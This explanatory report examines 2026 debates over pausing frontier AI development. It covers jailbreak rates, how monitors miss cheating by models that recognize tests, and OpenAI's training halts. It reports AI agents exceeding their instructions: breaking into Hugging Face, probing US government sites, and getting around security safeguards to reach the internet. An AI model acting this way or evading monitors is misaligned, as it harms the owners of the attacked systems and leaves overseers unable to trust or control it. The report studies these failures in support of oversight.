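Safeguards against misuse have improved too. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, general ways of getting around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

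In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards in 0.3% of attempts, compared with 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

More capable models can also help with the research needed to control them. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up work on problems people already know how to measure, but weaker evidence about frontier models, and the approach doesn't help with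 failures nobody has noticed.

### Why less visible misbehavior need not mean better control

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if testers can still detect most of the cheating. Suppose an older model cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 95% of the cases. A newer model cheats in only 2% of runs, but the monitor catches half of the cases. Detected cheating falls from 9.5% of runs to 1%, but undetected cheating doubles from 0.5% to 1%, even though the newer model cheats less often.

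Recognizing tests could distort the rate in a different way. If a model recognized four out of five tests and never cheated on those, but cheated in 4% of other runs, it would cheat in 0.8% of test runs. Its rate in real use could be five times as high. Nothing in Gray Swan's results suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves this way. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

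Training can also make misbehavior harder to detect. If a developer penalizes the cheating that its monitor catches, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the monitor misses. Learning to cheat undetected may cause wider problems. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

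Total harm also depends on how many tasks a model does and how important they are. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat 8,000 times in a million runs. If people trust a better-behaved model with more work and check it less, the total harm can rise even as the rate of cheating falls.

Researchers can partly separate real improvement from concealment by planting known faults in a model and checking how many the monitors find. They can also compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in real use. Developers hold nearly all of those records, so outside testers would need access to them to make this comparison.

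## Who has called for a pause, and has any developer stopped?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

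The laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not say what should happen if the rules weren't ready in time.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

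The limit would also have been hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so other developers could not be sure whether their own training runs would produce something "more powerful".

### Training after the letter

No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the following six months, but developers had not paused. In May 2023, Google announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. When Google presented the finished model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training that version took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times its estimate for GPT-4.

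OpenAI may not have started a larger run in those months. Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. But he didn't present this as a response to the letter, and the long wait for GPT-4.5 was more likely due to the company's trouble scaling up pretraining after GPT-4.

Musk set up xAI in the same month that he signed the call for a pause. The company later trained Grok 4, which took about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

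Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the models of that year were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In May 2023, he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but didn't ask anyone to stop.

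### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public support for doing so.

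The signatories were an unusually varied group. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's models. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Barack Obama and Joe Biden; and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people signed within a few months.

This demand was stricter than the one in 2023 because the ban had no end date, and its conditions could take decades to meet or never be met. But it was also looser, because it didn't affect any model that existed at the time and set no limit on training compute. A developer could go on scaling and maintain that it wasn't yet building superintelligence. It might not know when that stopped being true, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities a larger training run will bring.

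The leading developers carried on, and the United States did not enact a ban. But on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their limit would apply much later than a ban on development.

### What the public and researchers want

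In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research, and estimated that 51% of the population would support one and 25% would oppose it. YouGov polls that month found 58% to 61% support, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities thought its figure might be lower because its question was more neutral.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults to go with its 2025 statement. Of those surveyed, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute had an interest in the outcome, and respondents gave up nothing by saying that safety should come first. Support might be lower if the question mentioned delayed medicines or competition with China. Still, across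 the surveys, more Americans favor restraint than oppose it.

AI researchers were much more divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current rate and 38% faster progress. These answers predate capable agents and the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed a lot since.

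### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, some AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without much human oversight.

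On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

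The signatories of this statement wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask any company to stop or slow down, though people often describe the statement as a call for a pause. Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not say when anyone should use the tools, and they needed no condition for resuming because they proposed no immediate pause. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the option of slowing down later.

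Some signatories want more than the option to slow down. Axios reports that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The mild wording let people like Gao sign alongside executives. It also suited the companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many AI workers want to slow down now.

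The signatories wrote that intense competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. Yet within four months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some of their training.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work, at different times and for different reasons, while other work went on.

| Company | What it held back | When it began | When it resumed |
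|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research | July 2026 | Case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | July 2026 | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By mid-August 2026 | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that failed stricter security rules | August 2026 | Job by job |
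| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Announced around 25 September | Announced 23 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |

The fullest account of the summer is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

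OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to harden and attack its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs remained paused.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow down Astra's development until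 it had the right safeguards. Internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules had to stop, and eleven days later a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It does not say when the hold on the large run began. If the hold began with the first halt in July, it lasted at least four weeks. It is also unclear how much of the run OpenAI had completed before the hold, because the August post calls the run "planned" and the September post says that OpenAI restarted it.

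OpenAI's two posts describe halts to reinforcement learning and tool use, and neither mentions a halt to pretraining. Reinforcement learning was the obvious stage to halt because it is when models act in software environments and can break out of them. But a company can pause reinforcement learning for a month while it continues to pretrain a larger base model.

The halts led to new safeguards. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the run unless they establish within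 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computation needed for the work it covers by about 20%.

OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in, which gives a model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, so the two-week halt can't account for much of it. Astra may also have been better at detecting that the opportunity was planted.

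Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August, saying that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that could require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

### The second halt

On 25 September, four weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, they found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

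Hours later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. It did not name a test that the safeguards had to pass, or anyone outside the company who would judge them.

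*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model getting around security safeguards and gaining unauthorized access to the internet. The timing suggests the government websites were the reason, but OpenAI's remedy fits Lotz's explanation better. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company said on 23 October that it had tightened its security, barred internet access during frontier training, and resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems.

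The two announcements came exactly four weeks apart, though some of the work may have restarted earlier. This halt was broader than the one in July because it also covered internal use of the models. The need for a second halt so soon suggests that the safeguards OpenAI added over the summer weren't enough or didn't yet cover all of its models.

### The White House

The US government had shown during the summer that it could hold back finished models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted-access tiers after officials decided its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

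President Trump rejected a general slowdown. In the week of OpenAI's second halt, he met China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there, as Condon reports.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from the same period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei cites it for advocating industry-wide steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, rather than for any limit on superintelligence, which its name might suggest. Anthropic had given outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Evaluators with this access could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but granting it doesn't require the company to make such a promise.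 Amodei also welcomes a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic changed its position over the autumn. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and that developers must improve their models more slowly. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

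On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It wanted to use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the parameter values a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

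OpenAI stopped work already under way after its models had misbehaved, while Anthropic put off a run as a precaution. Anthropic's delay is the only one of the 2026 measures that the companies have described as postponing pretraining, the stage the scaling laws apply to.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial compared with a large pretraining run, which usually takes three to four months, but it is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

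Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much the company gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether it had just finished pretraining some new models and would spend the time post-training them, as it would have done anyway. That is plausible, because post-training and testing a model like the unreleased November one on Anthropic's loss curve could keep much of the company busy until January. But a company with enough chips can start its next pretraining run while it is still working on the last one, in which case the delay does set it back.

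Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, someone would probably blow the whistle if the delay were fake. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle whether it was real by reporting when the company had originally scheduled the run and how it used the chips instead. They could also report whether Anthropic had met its higher standard before training began, which only Anthropic can otherwise judge.

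Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), welcomed his essay as a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

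## Do growing abilities justify holding back further scaling?

A model that can do more is usually more useful, so growing abilities are not in themselves a reason to stop. The argument for a pause rests on five claims:

1. Further scaling will keep adding abilities.
2. Some of those abilities will be dangerous, and developers can't tell in advance when they will appear.
3. People's ability to control models isn't keeping up.
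4. A failure of control could be irreversible.
5. A pause is feasible, and people would use the time to improve control.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, guesses that slowing AI down would be worthwhile. Amodei wants developers to slow down without stopping. The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

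### Would a limit on scaling delay dangerous abilities?

Further scaling will probably keep adding abilities. But larger pretraining runs account for only about a quarter to a third of recent progress, so a developer that stopped enlarging its runs could still improve its models in other ways.

Anthropic's two measures from November would slow AI progress by different amounts. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while research continues, postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would do more. If it applied throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone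 the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These figures come from a speculative model with wide margins of error, but the comparison makes sense. If research continues during a delay, the postponed run starts with better methods and makes up much of the lost time. That favors the AI Futures Project's proposal to pause all AI research and development, though such a pause would be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs.

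### Does uncertainty favor stopping?

Belrose argued in 2023 that new abilities appear gradually and predictably if researchers measure them properly. Later work has made this harder to believe, especially for abilities that no existing model has, so a developer can't rule out that its next model will be dangerous.

For the same reason, nobody can say where developers should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop, but raised the figure to 85 after Anthropic announced its 14-day wait.

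Developers learn what a larger model can do largely by training it, so stopping further scaling reduces their uncertainty only if researchers can learn enough from existing models.

### Could people recover from a failure?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky, quoted by Belrose, thinks this won't work with very capable AI because "we have to get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". Soares makes a similar point using the example of a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch.

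Belrose replied that there is only one try if abilities jump suddenly, but that if each model is only modestly stronger than the last, people can use well-tested older models to help control the new one. She expected gradual progress because returns to compute diminish. She also pointed out that developers can read and change every parameter in a model, which nobody can do with a human brain, and argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to cause harm.

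But people can have access to a model's parameters without understanding them, and training strengthens whatever scores well, including undetected cheating. OpenAI had full access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face and still did not foresee the attack, but it recovered and added safeguards.

Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could do far more damage, perhaps taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it. Claims about extinction or a permanent loss of control also assume systems that people can no longer shut down, and there is no direct evidence about how likely that is.

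Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will escape ordinary forms of control. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can develop AI. Slow adoption gives people time to adjust to economic change, but it protects them less from accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test with no customer involved.

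### Does safety research need stronger models?

A pause helps only if researchers can use the time well. Belrose argues that they need capable models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3, she writes, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their mostly theoretical work did little good. She expected a pause at GPT-4's level to recreate those conditions.

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, and compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He therefore uses the argument Belrose made against a pause in 2023 to support slowing down now.

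Lifland doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough, even if AI speeds up safety research. He thinks making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years.

Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then slower progress. On these assumptions, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause briefly.

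Developers who save a pause for the end may not recognize the right moment, or may already depend on systems they can't control. Stopping too early also carries a risk, since people who conclude that a pause was pointless may refuse to pause again. Grace considers the argument for waiting plausible but unproven. She adds that time is useful for more than technical research, because public opinion and relations between countries can change a lot in a year.

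### The overhang objection

Chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, and developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended. Overhang is the amount by which developers could quickly increase their models' abilities if they were free to. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit.

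Belrose thinks both are likely. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Governments could lift the limit gradually, but she doubts that politics would allow it.

The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause is harmful only if the rebound is so fast that, by the time models reach a given level of ability, safety research is further behind than it would have been without the pause.

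A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what this takes. Suppose that without a pause, dangerous models would arrive in three years, and that researchers would spend those years studying steadily stronger models. With a two-year pause, researchers first get two years with today's models. Developers then take only a year and a half, instead of three years, to reach the dangerous level. If a year with stronger models is worth w years with today's models, the pause leaves researchers better off when

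2 + 1.5w > 3w

which means that w must be below 1.33. If developers instead caught up completely, within one year, the pause would help only if w were below 1, so that today's models were the more useful ones to study. The objection therefore succeeds if developers can catch up almost completely and stronger models teach researchers much more. It fails if either of these is untrue.

How much developers could catch up after a pause depends partly on chips. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last. Epoch AI has measured growth in compute per dollar of 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate the gain would be only 3.3-fold. But companies would probably keep buying chips during the pause. If the compute available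 for a single run grew as fast as chip production, 2.5-fold a year, the first run after a three-year pause could be about 16 times as large as the last one before it.

History offers little guidance on whether pausing a technology leads to faster growth later. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found only one case in which an outside event paused a technology and faster growth followed. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the land speed record, which began a period of rapid progress. A commenter on the same post suggested warships, because the United States built 141 aircraft carriers after a naval treaty ended in 1936, but the Second World War would have caused a building boom without any treaty.

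OpenAI's record is a closer parallel. After the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, its models' loss fell unusually fast in 2026. But on average, the loss has fallen only half as fast since GPT-4 as it did in the year before GPT-4. By this measure, the rebound only partly made up for the slowdown, though diminishing returns might have slowed progress anyway.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to an essay against pausing, argues that compute overhang hardly matters because automating AI research will speed up progress far more than the overhang would. If so, a pause that stops large training runs but lets AI systems keep doing research would not address the greater danger.

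### Would China or anyone else stop too?

Amodei opposes a halt because he believes that democratic countries must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

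The concern about China is serious because the American lead is short. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, scores about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index as GPT-5 did in August 2025. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers might catch up within a year or so. But Chinese developers would probably slow down too, to the extent that they copy American methods or train on the outputs of American models.

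Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks a slowdown must last many years, which would be impossible without China, so he wants the United States to pause first, to buy time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Belrose expects such negotiations to fail because each country could gain a great deal by refusing to sign or by cheating. When a commenter defended a pause as a stopgap until stronger international rules were in place, Belrose replied that nobody can assume a pause would lead to such rules.

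Grace uses simple games to question whether the competition is an arms race. In one game, two sides each decide whether to spend one unit building powerful AI. A side that builds alone can take the other's ten units. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The table gives the average result for one side.

| Its choice | The other side doesn't build | The other side builds |
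|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so both can hold back as long as each expects the other to. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, a side gains by building even if the other holds back, and the game becomes an ordinary arms race. But Grace scores extinction as no worse than losing the race. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 8%. In practice, each government will act on its own estimate of the risk, and one that puts it at 2% will still want to race.

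In another example, Grace finds that one side should put all its effort into safety even though its rival is racing and badly controlled AI has only a 7% chance of causing catastrophe. This result depends on her assumption that safety research helps the rival half as much as it helps the side that does it, and it would change if the rival ignored the research.

Grace also argues that restraint would not be unusual. Concerns about safety or ethics have slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning, and countries have often adopted similar limits without a treaty. Belrose thinks such precedents are weak because AI will be far more useful than chemical weapons, which most countries have agreed to ban. Grace's examples also show that caution can be deadly. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000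 people a year worldwide.

### Do the companies have other motives?

Some critics suspect that AI companies support a slowdown because it helps their business. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Semafor's technology editor Reed Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

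The argument for slowing down can be right even if a company would profit from it, but the profit is a reason to look closely at who would lose out. A limit set just above the leading model would protect the leader from competitors, while a company that delays its own work gives something up. Lifland estimates that Anthropic gave up little in November.

### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If the average person has 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 with successful superintelligence, building it now raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it would extend the average remaining life only to 60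 years, the limit is about 33%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. His simplest answer is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t is the best delay in years, p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ and m₁. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

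| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is often short when research reduces risk very quickly, because little risk soon remains. It is also often short when research is very slow, because waiting then removes too little risk to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

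Some of these delays are too short because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. That rate implies an average of 40 more years of life if everyone is equally likely to die at any time. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The justified delay is somewhat shorter, though still several years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. A 5% risk still justifies no delay.

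The calculation also counts only people alive today. Bostrom presents this as one perspective among several. He notes his earlier finding that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and waiting reduces the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warns that even larger risks would be rational for people who care only about their own survival. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed that he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

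Delaying superintelligence need not delay every benefit of AI. Grace thinks applying existing methods to medicine could already do a lot for health and longevity. The more people can achieve with the models they have, the less they would lose from a pause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that going ahead with superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of permanent catastrophe, that each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and that each year of waiting costs 1% of the benefits. If immediate success is worth 100 and catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of waiting T years is

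100 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.9^T) × 0.99^T

Going ahead at once is worth 80, and waiting one year is worth 81.2. The value peaks at 84.3 with an eight-year delay, when the remaining risk is just under 9%. With a 20-year delay, it falls to slightly below 80. The table shows how the best delay changes with the assumptions.

| Scenario | Risk without delay | Risk reduction per year | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay |
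|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20% | 10% | 1% | 8 years |
| Lower risk | 5% | 10% | 1% | None |
| Slower safety research | 20% | 2% | 1% | None |
| Costlier waiting | 20% | 10% | 3% | None |
| Future generations count heavily | 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 29 years |
| Most safety gains come early | 20% | 30% the first year, then 2% | 1% | 1 year |

Changing any one of the three starting numbers can reverse the answer. With the other two fixed, delay stops being worthwhile if the risk is below about 9%, if research removes less than about 4% of it a year, or if waiting loses more than about 2.4% a year. The amount of risk that research removes is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can measure it directly. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about a pause, because one expects research to remove much more of the risk in the extra time.

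The formula also leaves out any harmful side effects of the pause. After a two-year pause, the remaining risk would be 16.2%. If an overhang or a less careful developer taking the lead raised it above 18.4%, the pause would do more harm than good.

### How long a halt does the argument support?

The case for a brief halt needs the fewest assumptions. A developer that has found a specific fault can stop the affected work until it has fixed it, regardless of anyone's views on extinction or China. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026. A developer that is ahead can also use some of its lead for extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only months apart, so a halt by one of them can't provide the years that Lifland thinks necessary.

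A conditional halt lasts until developers meet some standard of safety. It fits the uncertainty better than a halt with a fixed end date, because it ends early if the models turn out to be safe and continues if they don't. Amodei opposes a general halt but supports something like this for individual models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to airplanes and wants independent testing before release, with a government power to block models that fail. In November he extended the proposed power to training and internal use. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, though he expects disputes over how to judge the risks.

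The argument for a conditional halt depends on how well tests can measure a system's risk. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a given safety test 20% of the time. It would still pass three independent tests in a row 51% of the time, compared with 73% for a system with a 10% risk, so a few tests would hardly distinguish the two. Results are even less reliable when models can recognize that they are being tested. If lifting the halt instead requires proof that a system is safe, nobody may ever be able to provide it, and the halt could become permanent.

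An indefinite halt requires much stronger assumptions, because it has to cover the whole world and gets harder to enforce as chips and methods improve. Yudkowsky accepts this. In a passage Grace quotes, he argues that even if every powerful developer held back, weaker ones would eventually be able to build the same systems unless progress in hardware and software also stopped everywhere. He has also written that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a moratorium. Belrose fears that the global authority needed to enforce a halt could become a permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself.

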